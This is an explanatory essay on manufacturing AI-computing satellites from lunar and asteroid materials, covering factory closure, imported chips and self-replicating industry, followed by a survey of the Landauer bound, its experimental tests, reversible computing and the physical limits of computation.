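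Work on the Moon itself has hardly gone beyond handling soil. In March 2025 Firefly's Blue Ghost lander collected soil with a jet of gas and used electric fields to clear dust from test surfaces. The dust clearing is encouraging because, according to Matthews, lunar dust is abrasive and electrically charged and clings to solar panels. A few days later, a lander carrying NASA's ice-prospecting drill fell on its side. The drill moved as intended but couldn't reach the soil.

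A factory adding just one gigawatt of computing a year would have to make about 0.8 kg of finished parts every second. In a sixth of a second, it would make parts weighing as much as all the oxygen MOXIE ever produced.

### Structure and radiators

Frames and radiators are the easiest satellite parts to make from lunar metal, and they would replace a lot of cargo from Earth. A sheet of aluminium 1 mm thick weighs 2.7 kg per square metre, slightly more than the carbon-fibre radiators in Forethought's conservative case. The extra mass would matter little because launching a kilogram from the Moon takes so little energy.

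The ammonia inside the radiator is harder to find because it is made of nitrogen and hydrogen, and ordinary lunar soil contains no more than about 100 parts per million of either. Polar ice could supply the hydrogen. When NASA crashed a spacecraft into a dark crater near the Moon's south pole in 2009, the impact threw up material containing about 5.6% water. Importing the coolant would also be practical, because a satellite needs far less coolant than metal.

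Most experiments so far have made building materials. In 2025 China's Deep Space Exploration Laboratory demonstrated a machine that melts simulated soil into bricks with concentrated sunlight, and China plans to test brick-making on the Moon around 2029. Bricks could be used for landing pads and walls, but satellites need thin metal sheet, leak-tight tubes and reliable welds. Shubov proposes shaping metal with ordinary industrial machines, most of which can produce their own weight in products within a few days. Making these machines, with their bearings, motors and cutting tools, is harder.

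### Glass and solar cells

Lunar soil has plenty of silicon, but solar cells need it to be extremely pure. On Earth, the usual method turns impure silicon into a gas with hydrogen and chlorine, then back into a solid. Refining takes roughly 200 megajoules per kilogram in all. A kilowatt of ordinary cells contains only about 1.3 kg of silicon, so three days of output would match the energy used to refine it. But the process also needs hydrogen and chlorine, both scarce on the Moon.

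Blue Origin avoids those chemicals by passing a current through molten soil at about 1,600 °C. This separates out iron, silicon and aluminium and releases oxygen. The company reported in 2023 that it had purified silicon to more than 99.999% and made working solar cells, cover glass and aluminium wire, all from simulated soil. It hasn't published the cells' size, efficiency or production rate. The project passed a major design review in 2025, and Blue Origin planned to test an automated version in simulated lunar conditions in 2026.

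Felix Lang's group at the University of Potsdam took a simpler approach in 2025, melting simulated lunar soil into glass and coating it with a thin layer of perovskite. The resulting solar cells were about 10% efficient. One kilogram of perovskite ingredients from Earth would cover about 400 square metres, enough to generate about 54 kilowatts at that efficiency. Durability remains a problem, since perovskites on Earth often degrade within a few years.

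Solar-powered factories also have to deal with lunar nights that last 14 days. Storing enough energy to run through one would take about 1.8 tonnes of lithium batteries for every kilowatt the factory uses. A factory could instead shut down for half of each month, use nuclear power, or sit on one of the ridges near the south pole that get sunlight most of the time. NASA wants a 100-kilowatt reactor on the Moon, which could supply enough energy to make about 39 tonnes of aluminium a year. The highland soil near the polar ridges, however, is poor in titanium, one of the three metals and semiconductors that SpaceX wants to mine.

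### Chips

Nobody has made a modern processor from lunar material, real or simulated. Obtaining silicon is a small part of the problem, because making chips also requires chemicals, gases, and water. In 2002 a study led by Eric Williams estimated that making a 2-gram memory chip took 72 grams of chemicals, 700 grams of gases such as nitrogen, and 32 kg of water. Today's processors take many more steps to make than that chip did.

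A lunar chip factory could recycle its water, but if it imported its chemicals, they would weigh 36 times as much as the finished chips. The factory would also need machines that depend on thousands of specialist suppliers. One of ASML's most advanced machines for printing circuits weighs around 150 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts. Until a lunar industry could make most of those chemicals and parts, importing finished chips would take far less cargo.

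### What asteroids could add

Some asteroids contain the elements that the Moon lacks. NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft brought 122 grams back from the asteroid Bennu in 2023, and the material was nearly 5% carbon, hundreds of times the level in lunar soil. It also contained nitrogen and minerals that hold water. Other asteroids contain metallic iron and nickel, which need no smelting to remove oxygen. Shubov estimates that one of them, Psyche, contains 10¹⁶ tonnes of nickel-rich steel. NASA's Psyche spacecraft is due there in 2029 and should show how much of the asteroid is really metal.

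Asteroid gravity is so weak that lifting material takes almost no energy, but the journeys are long. OSIRIS-REx took seven years to bring back 122 grams. Sunlight in the main belt is about a seventh as strong as at Earth, so a factory there would need about seven times the solar panel area. Asteroids look more useful as a later source of carbon and nitrogen than as a place to build the first factory.

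### How far imported chips can go

Closure is the share of a factory's own parts and supplies that it can make itself, usually by mass. The same calculation works for a satellite. If lunar factories make a fraction c of it, each tonne from Earth supports

1/(1 − c)

tonnes of finished satellites. At 95% closure this is 20 tonnes, and at 99% it is 100.

Whether 95% is realistic depends on what has to be shipped to the Moon. The silicon in an Nvidia H100 and its memory weighs about 3 grams, or 4 grams per kilowatt. Enough of this silicon for a terawatt of computing would weigh 4,000 tonnes, about 40 Starship loads. But an AI computer also contains circuit boards, power converters, connectors and cold plates. If Nvidia cuts the mass of a rack to a third, as it hopes, the whole computer will weigh about 3.9 kg per kilowatt.

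| Imported from Earth | Mass per kilowatt | Closure of a 25 kg/kW satellite | Satellite mass per tonne imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole computer | 3.9 kg | 84% | 6 tonnes |
| Most a 95% target allows | 1.25 kg | 95% | 20 tonnes |
| Bare silicon only | 0.004 kg | 99.98% | 6,000 tonnes |

To reach 95%, lunar factories would have to make most of the computer other than its chips. A lighter satellite makes this harder because the computer is a larger share of its mass. At Musk's target of 10 kg per kilowatt, a computer weighing 3.9 kg per kilowatt is 39% of the mass.

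Landing cargo on the Moon also takes much more launch capacity than putting it in low orbit, because Starship has to refuel in orbit first. Estimates range from about eight to almost 20 tanker flights for each landing. With ten tanker flights and 100 tonnes delivered, a tonne on the Moon takes 11 times as much launch capacity as a tonne in low orbit. Importing 5% of each satellite would then use 55% of the capacity needed to launch the whole satellite from Earth. Importing the entire computer would use about 170%, so building the rest of the satellite on the Moon would increase the launch capacity needed. Lunar oxygen could reduce the number of tanker flights. Operators could also avoid landing the computers by launching them into a high orbit, where robots would install them in satellites arriving from the Moon.

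None of this would make computing dramatically cheaper at current chip prices. Even if lunar factories supplied everything except the computing hardware for free, the total cost in Forethought's $100 scenario would fall by only 27%.

The stronger argument for the Moon is scale, but the supply of chips would eventually limit growth there, as it would with launches from Earth. Adding a terawatt of computing capacity a year would take about 600 million AI chips annually. Chips are light enough that Earth could keep supplying them for a long time, but growth in space would then depend on how fast chip factories on Earth could expand. A self-expanding industry is supposed to end that dependence.

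### Factories that build factories

In 1980 a NASA summer study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, designed a lunar factory that would make copies of itself. It would start from a 100-tonne seed, the smallest set of machines that could begin the process, and take a year to build each copy. The engineers thought the factory could make 90 to 96% of its own mass, with electronics and precision parts coming from Earth.

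If every copy also doubled in a year, 18 doublings would turn 100 tonnes into 26 million tonnes. A factory that can make its own mass in a year could instead make the same mass of satellites, which would supply roughly a terawatt. But in the eighteenth year it would need 0.5 to 1.3 million tonnes of parts from Earth. That is about as much as Musk hopes to launch to low orbit each year, and all of it would have to land on the Moon. Making most parts on the Moon therefore delays the launch limit but doesn't remove it, as long as the share imported from Earth stays fixed.

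*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger et al., 2013) describes an industry whose closure, the share of its own parts it can make, rises over time. The first machines are crude and can make only some of their own parts. Each generation builds better machines than the last, until the industry needs nothing from Earth. In the paper's model, landing 12 tonnes over about 20 years produces 156 tonnes of equipment, while landing 41 tonnes and manufacturing faster produces 40,000 tonnes. This large gap shows that the result depends strongly on the assumed production speed.

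Shubov considers a fully self-replicating factory too uncertain to plan around and proposes a "guided" one that keeps importing its most complicated machinery. People on Earth would run a factory on the Moon remotely, and astronauts would run one anywhere else. Shubov expects about 50 doublings to produce a civilisation with 10¹⁹ tonnes of structures and machines, which implies a starting mass of about 9,000 tonnes. The civilisation's final power supply of 3 × 10²⁴ watts looks inconsistent with its final mass. At 11 kg per kilowatt, the lightest of the nuclear designs Shubov cites for multi-megawatt stations, the power stations alone would weigh three times the 10¹⁹ tonnes given for all structures and machines.

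| Study | Seed mass | Doubling time | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1980 | 100 tonnes | 1 year | 4 to 10% of mass |
| Metzger and colleagues | 12 to 41 tonnes, landed in stages | 2 to 5 years, implied by the totals | Fall to zero |
| Shubov | About 9,000 tonnes, implied | Under a year, as a goal | Complicated machinery |

The energy supply would allow doubling times shorter than any of these. If a quarter of a factory's mass is a power station weighing 16 kg per kilowatt, and each kilogram of new machinery takes 80 megajoules, the factory could supply the energy to build its own mass in new machinery in about two months. The longer times in the studies allow for mining, shaping and assembly, but none of the three tested a complete factory, and Shubov states that nobody had built one.

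### What AI labour would change

AI could reduce the design time and remove the need for a growing human crew, two of the obstacles in these studies. Shubov estimates that planning the equipment to shape and assemble parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. A hundred thousand AI systems, each working as fast as a human engineer, could do that much planning in a few years. In Shubov's plan, the crew grows with the factory, which would soon become impossible on Mercury or in the asteroid belt. Autonomous robots that run and repair the factory would remove this limit. They would also avoid the delay of about 2.6 seconds in controlling a machine on the Moon from Earth.

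AI labour wouldn't change the scarcity of carbon and nitrogen in lunar soil or the length of the lunar night. AI could find processes that use less of the scarce elements, but they would still need testing, and some tests take years. For example, running a thousand reactors in parallel doesn't shorten a test of whether an electrode lasts five years in molten soil, although accelerated tests can give early warning of failure.

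The closure calculation also has to include robots, because the factory has to replace them. Jim Cantrell, an early SpaceX executive, told Gerut that robots need only electricity and "a little bit of lubrication in the joints". But ordinary lubricants are made of carbon and hydrogen, and the robots would also need motors, sensors, batteries and chips. An industry that doubled its number of robots every year would also have to double its supply of these parts, whether it made them on the Moon or imported them from Earth.

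## The minimum energy of computation

The amount of computing an industry in space could do would depend on the efficiency of its chips as well as the power it collected. A computer must release a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer bound, for each bit of information it erases. Computers can avoid some of this heat by erasing fewer bits, but they have to run slowly to do so.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

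In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Rolf Landauer pictured a bit as a particle in one of two valleys separated by a hill. The left valley stands for 0 and the right for 1. Erasing the bit means moving the particle to the right valley, wherever it started.

Someone who knows that the particle is on the left can push it over the hill and recover all the energy by slowing it on the way down. If they know it is already on the right, they can leave it alone. Neither case uses up energy, but each needs a different procedure, and a computer normally applies the same procedure whatever the data.

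Erasure needs friction, and friction produces heat. Without friction, no single push could bring the particle to rest on the right from either side. The laws of motion work equally well backwards, so in reverse the same push would have to send a particle at rest on the right to two different places. That is impossible, because a particle's position and speed determine a single path.

Landauer found the minimum amount by counting states. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of states a system could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing a random bit halves W, so the bit's entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, by the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, this takes heat of

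Q ≥ kT ln 2

or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K.

The bound applies to any step that loses information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Two random inputs carry two bits of information, and the output carries 0.81 bits. A gate that discards its inputs therefore loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 0.82 kT of heat. Landauer gave 1.18 kT for an equivalent example, apparently because he left out the factor of ln 2.

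Some philosophers of physics object that Landauer's principle only restates the second law. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, largely agrees, but the principle still limits computers, since a machine that beat the bound would break the second law. John Earman and John Norton raised a second objection, describing a program with two branches that each reset the memory by a reversible route. Bennett replies that when the branches rejoin, the machine loses the bit that recorded which one it followed, even though no instruction in the program deletes anything.

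### What the experiments measured

Nobody tested the bound directly for half a century because the heat is so small. Physicists eventually tested it by tracking a particle's movements and calculating the heat from the forces on it.

In *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto describe the first test, which their group published in 2012. They held a glass bead, two micrometres across, in water with a laser that switched rapidly between two spots, which acted as the two valleys. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the hill, moved the water so that it dragged the bead to one side, and raised the hill again. The bead released less heat when they did this more slowly. Extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.69 kT. But the bead ended in the correct valley at most about 95% of the time, so the erasure was incomplete.

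In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) achieved complete erasure. A camera followed a 200-nanometre particle, and a computer adjusted the voltages around it every 10 milliseconds to imitate two valleys with a much higher hill between them. Slow erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. They then lowered and raised the hill in the same way without tilting the valleys, so the particle ended on either side at random and no information was lost. This took only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The comparison is the best evidence for Landauer's argument because it separates the energy used to erase information from the energy used to move the particle.

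The bound applies only to the average, and some single runs used less energy because random kicks from the water happened to help. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) also describes a test with unequal valleys in which the average work fell below kT ln 2. This is consistent with Landauer's principle because a particle that moves from a narrow valley to a wide one gains entropy, which reduces the work required. Resetting it to the narrow valley takes correspondingly more work.

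### Why fast operation costs more

Dragging a bead through water twice as fast takes twice the force over the same distance, and so releases twice the heat. For an erasure lasting a time τ, the average work is about

W = kT(ln 2 + B/τ)

where B depends on the memory. For Bérut and colleagues' bead it was about 8 seconds, so erasing the bit in one second would take nearly 9 kT. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) shows that even the best possible procedure has an extra cost that grows as 1/τ. Smaller memories have a smaller B because their particles have less far to travel.

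In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) used a tiny beam that vibrates about 1,100 times a second. An erasure lasting about a fifth of a second took within 1% of the minimum work, 0.69 kT. They also trained a neural network to design faster procedures. For an erasure lasting about a millisecond, the network's procedure took a quarter of the work of a simple one. At such speeds the beam has no time to pass its heat to the air, so halving its range of states doubles its temperature. This takes at least kT of work instead of 0.69 kT.

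*Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling* (Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet, 2022) suggests that erasure may also have a minimum time of about ħ/kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. This is 25 femtoseconds at 300 K and ten times longer at 30 K. An H100 chip's clock period is about half a nanosecond, roughly 20,000 times the limit at 300 K.

Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, counted single electrons in a silicon memory cell of the kind computers use for main memory. The cell used more energy than the theoretical minimum even when they gave it effectively unlimited time. It stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, which has one lowest-energy state instead of one each for 0 and 1. A stored 0 or 1 is therefore always out of equilibrium, and its energy turns into heat as soon as the cell opens to be rewritten.

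By Shimizu and colleagues' formula, this heat is about ½z²kT, where z is the gap between the stored charge and the dividing line between 0 and 1, measured in standard deviations of the thermal noise. For an error rate of one in 500, z must be 2.9 and the heat is 4.3 kT, six times the bound. For an error rate below one in 10¹⁵, z must be about 8 and the heat is 32 kT, or 46 times the bound, whatever the size of the capacitor. They expect the same constraint to apply to most modern electronics, since transistors and capacitors are its basic parts.

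The table compares these results with a test on nanomagnets, from IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule Nanomagnetic Switch Supports Fundamental Limit of Computing*.

| Memory | Heat or work per erased bit, when slow |
|---|---|
| Landauer bound | 0.69 kT |
| Bead in a laser trap | 0.72 kT |
| Particle in a feedback trap | 0.71 kT |
| Vibrating beam | 0.69 kT, to within 1% |
| Nanomagnet | About 1.4 kT |
| Silicon memory cell, one error in 500 | About 4.3 kT, calculated |

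### How far today's chips are from the bound

Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 700 watts. That is 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, or 250 million times kT ln 2 at 300 K.

This ratio exaggerates the gap, because an arithmetic operation discards far more than one bit. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and keeping a 16-bit answer discards at least 16 bits. A multiplier also discards information at its internal gates, and the chip needs more circuits to fetch the numbers and control the work. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock tick. If a tenth of them switch, the energy per switch, including the energy used in the wires, is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which is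 17,000 times the bound.

No conventional chip could reach the bound of kT ln 2, because a bit held by an energy barrier that low would be useless. Thermal noise crosses a barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half when E is kT ln 2. Ho and colleagues therefore assume that a reliable switch needs 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or about 10 to 350 times the bound.

Wires are harder to improve than transistors. Each time a signal changes, the chip charges or discharges a wire, and the energy this takes depends on the wire's length and the square of the voltage. The charge a wire holds per volt and per centimetre has barely changed in 15 years. Ho and colleagues estimate that sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule), four times their figure for a 16-bit operation. Fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5,000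 femtojoules.

"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule for the best possible conventional chip. The estimate combines ranges for the energy of a switch, the number of switches, and the length and voltage of the wires. If a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, such a chip would be about 207 times as efficient as the H100. The uncertainty is a factor of five either way, so the possible improvement could easily be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

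Even at the central estimate, each 16-bit operation would use over a million times kT ln 2. The 207-fold improvement is fewer than eight doublings. Ho and colleagues report that the efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate chips would achieve it around 2043. To compute more after that, industry in space would need either more power or a different kind of chip. The estimate excludes optical links, computing inside memory and reversible circuits.

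### Cold computers need large radiators

The Landauer bound falls with temperature, so an ideal computer at 30 K could erase ten times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K. But a cold radiator sheds very little heat. A black surface emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, and each erasure releases kT ln 2, so the number of erasures per second that each square metre can support is

σT⁴/(kT ln 2) = σT³/(k ln 2)

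At 300 K this is 1.6 × 10²³. At 30 K it is a thousand times less.

Refrigerating the chips doesn't lower the total minimum energy of erasing a bit, which depends on the radiator's temperature. Cooling the chips to 30 K while the radiator stays at 300 K cuts the minimum heat from each erasure to a tenth, but an ideal heat pump must then do work equal to nine times that heat to move it to the radiator. The total is the same as for erasing the bit at 300 K.

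The table applies this to a sphere that uses the Sun's whole output and radiates heat from its outer surface. It assumes that all the sunlight becomes useful power, whereas present solar cells convert about a fifth.

| Radiator temperature | Erasures per second | Radius, in Earth–Sun distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 0.16 |
| 300 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.7 |
| 100 K | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 16 |
| 30 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 170 |

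Cooling a Dyson sphere from 300 K to 30 K allows ten times as many bit erasures for the same power but requires 10,000 times the radiating area. At 0.1 kg per square metre, the lightest collectors considered for a Dyson swarm, the 300 K sphere would need about a quarter of Mercury's mass. The 30 K sphere would need 140 times Earth's mass, and its radius would be more than five times Neptune's distance from the Sun.

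If material is scarcer than sunlight, hot computers are the better choice. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, Wright (2023) concludes that the best use of mass is generally a very small, hot sphere. Wright also finds little or no advantage in Robert Bradbury's nested shells, where each layer runs on the heat of the one inside it.

With Bradbury's two shells, at 394 K and 197 K, the inner shell adds material but does not increase the total amount of computing. The outer shell gets half as much useful power as the inner one but erases twice as many bits per joule, so the two shells erase equal numbers of bits. A single shell at 197 K, running directly on sunlight, would erase as many bits as both together.

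### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies only when information is lost, so a computer that loses none could in principle go below it. Landauer saw that a gate could be made reversible by keeping enough of its inputs. But he expected such a machine to fill up with intermediate results, and erasing them would use the energy it had saved. Bennett solved this problem in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973). His computer saves every intermediate result, copies the final answer to blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the intermediate memory to its blank state without erasing anything. Landauer later changed his mind, and *Information is physical* (1991) opens by stating that no step in a computer has an unavoidable energy requirement.

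Real circuits can save energy in a similar way by moving charge gently. An ordinary chip connects a wire of capacitance C straight to a supply at voltage V, which turns ½CV² into heat. If the voltage instead rises steadily over a time t, the current is CV/t and the heat in a resistance R is

(CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × RC/t

Charging a circuit over 100 times its natural response time, RC, cuts the heat to 2% of the usual amount. The power supply must also take the charge back afterwards and reuse it. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which moving charge through a resistor released much less than kT ln 2 of heat, as long as no information was lost.

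The main drawback of reversible chips is speed. Using a tenth of the energy per operation means running at a tenth of the speed, so the same work takes ten times as many chips. At present prices this is not worthwhile, even in orbit. In Forethought's $100 scenario, ten times the computing hardware would cost $256 billion per gigawatt and save at most $9.4 billion on everything else. Reversible chips would make sense in space only if they became very cheap compared with power and radiators.

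Slowing down also has diminishing returns, because transistors constantly leak a little current and a slower operation gives them longer to leak. Running calculations backwards roughly doubles the number of steps, and saving intermediate results takes memory. Ho and colleagues add that designers would have to substantially rework circuits so that signals arrive at the right times.

Errors set a lower limit on the energy a reversible computer uses. A random fault adds information that the computer can't remove by running backwards, so correcting the fault means erasing bits. If one operation in a million leaves a bit wrong, the faults add about 0.00002 bits of information per operation, and erasing that information takes at least the same fraction of kT ln 2 in energy. A reliable reversible computer could therefore use far less energy per step than the Landauer bound, but not zero.

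Nature comes closer to reversible computing than engineers have. Bennett gives the example of copying DNA into RNA, a process whose chemical steps can run in either direction. Reversible electronics is still at the test-chip stage. The start-up Vaire Computing designed a 2025 prototype to recover energy from an arithmetic circuit, but an AI processor needs much more than such a circuit.

### Saving energy until the universe is colder

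In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) propose that humans see no aliens because advanced civilisations might be asleep, storing their energy until the universe is colder and each joule allows more computation. The expansion of the universe is cooling the background radiation of space, which is now at 2.7 K. They calculate that the temperature will level off near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K in about 1.4 trillion years, when each joule could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as today.

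The sleepers would need to compute extremely slowly when they woke, because their own waste heat would warm them. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies. Even if it used only one watt, it would stay at about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ K, which is 10¹⁹ times the final background temperature. If it used its energy 10,000 times more slowly, it could erase ten times as many bits in total. Near 10⁻³⁰ K, radiating away the heat from erasing one bit would take 10¹⁷ years.

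They consider 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects, rather than heat, limit how reliably matter can store bits. The background will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years. The gain over computing at 2.7 K is then about 270 million, not 10³⁰.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) accept the Landauer bound but reject the conclusion of Sandberg and colleagues, who assume that the entropy from erased bits has to go into the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues point out that it can go into any matter that hasn't yet reached its maximum entropy.

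Take a hot rock and a cold rock. A heat engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the cold rock. This can continue until the rocks reach the same temperature, and the number of bits erased is

(S_max − S)/(k ln 2)

where S is the rocks' total entropy at the start and S_max their total at the end. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the formula. Waiting for a colder universe therefore gains nothing, and a civilisation can use the rocks now without giving up a larger reward later.

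A civilisation benefits from waiting only when it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to a single temperature. Its only remaining source of power is then the temperature difference between that matter and the cooling sky. Using this difference a little at a time wastes nearly all of it, because each small drop in temperature yields erasures in proportion to the square of the drop. Splitting the cooling into ten times as many steps therefore gives about a tenth of the total erasures. Even at that stage, the civilisation could enclose some of the background radiation in large boxes and use it as another cold body.

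The reply is convincing as long as the universe contains stars, gas and planets at different temperatures, which it will for a very long time. It also removes most of the explanation for the missing aliens, since a civilisation would do better to take control of matter early than to sleep. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out much of the physics of an expanding universe, so the very distant future is less certain.

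A Dyson swarm that radiates into space sends its entropy into the background, the one case where both sides agree that waiting could help. But the Sun's light goes there whether or not anyone uses it first. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star loses less than 0.1% of its mass by shining, so a civilisation that could turn matter directly into energy would lose little by using sunlight while it waits.

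### Lloyd's limits, and a satellite built this decade

Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a computer can run. A system with energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state. Physicist Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* uses such rules to bound what any computer could do. Converting one kilogram of matter entirely into energy gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Such a computer would be a ball of radiation as violent as a nuclear explosion. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same reasoning to the universe to bound how many bits it can hold and how many operations it can have performed since it began.

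These limits do not affect the design of a satellite like SpaceX's AI1. With 120 kilowatts of power and the H100's efficiency, AI1 would perform 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and about 2.5 × 10²¹ transistor switches per second. If each switch released only the Landauer minimum at 60 °C, the chips would produce 8 watts of heat. Under the quantum speed limit, the energy that the H100 uses for one switch would be enough to complete it in less than a hundred-millionth of a clock cycle.

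The temperature rule doesn't help much either, because the energy present chips use to charge wires depends on voltage, not directly on temperature. Leakage does depend on temperature, and it matters more than the bound. Warming the coolant from 45 to 60 °C raises the bound by only 5%, but it raises a real chip's energy per token by an estimated 29%.

Better conventional chips would make a much larger difference. At Ho and colleagues' central limit, AI1 could do the work of 120 kilowatts of H100s with about 580 watts and shed the heat with a radiator of less than one square metre. Data centres on the ground could use the same chips.
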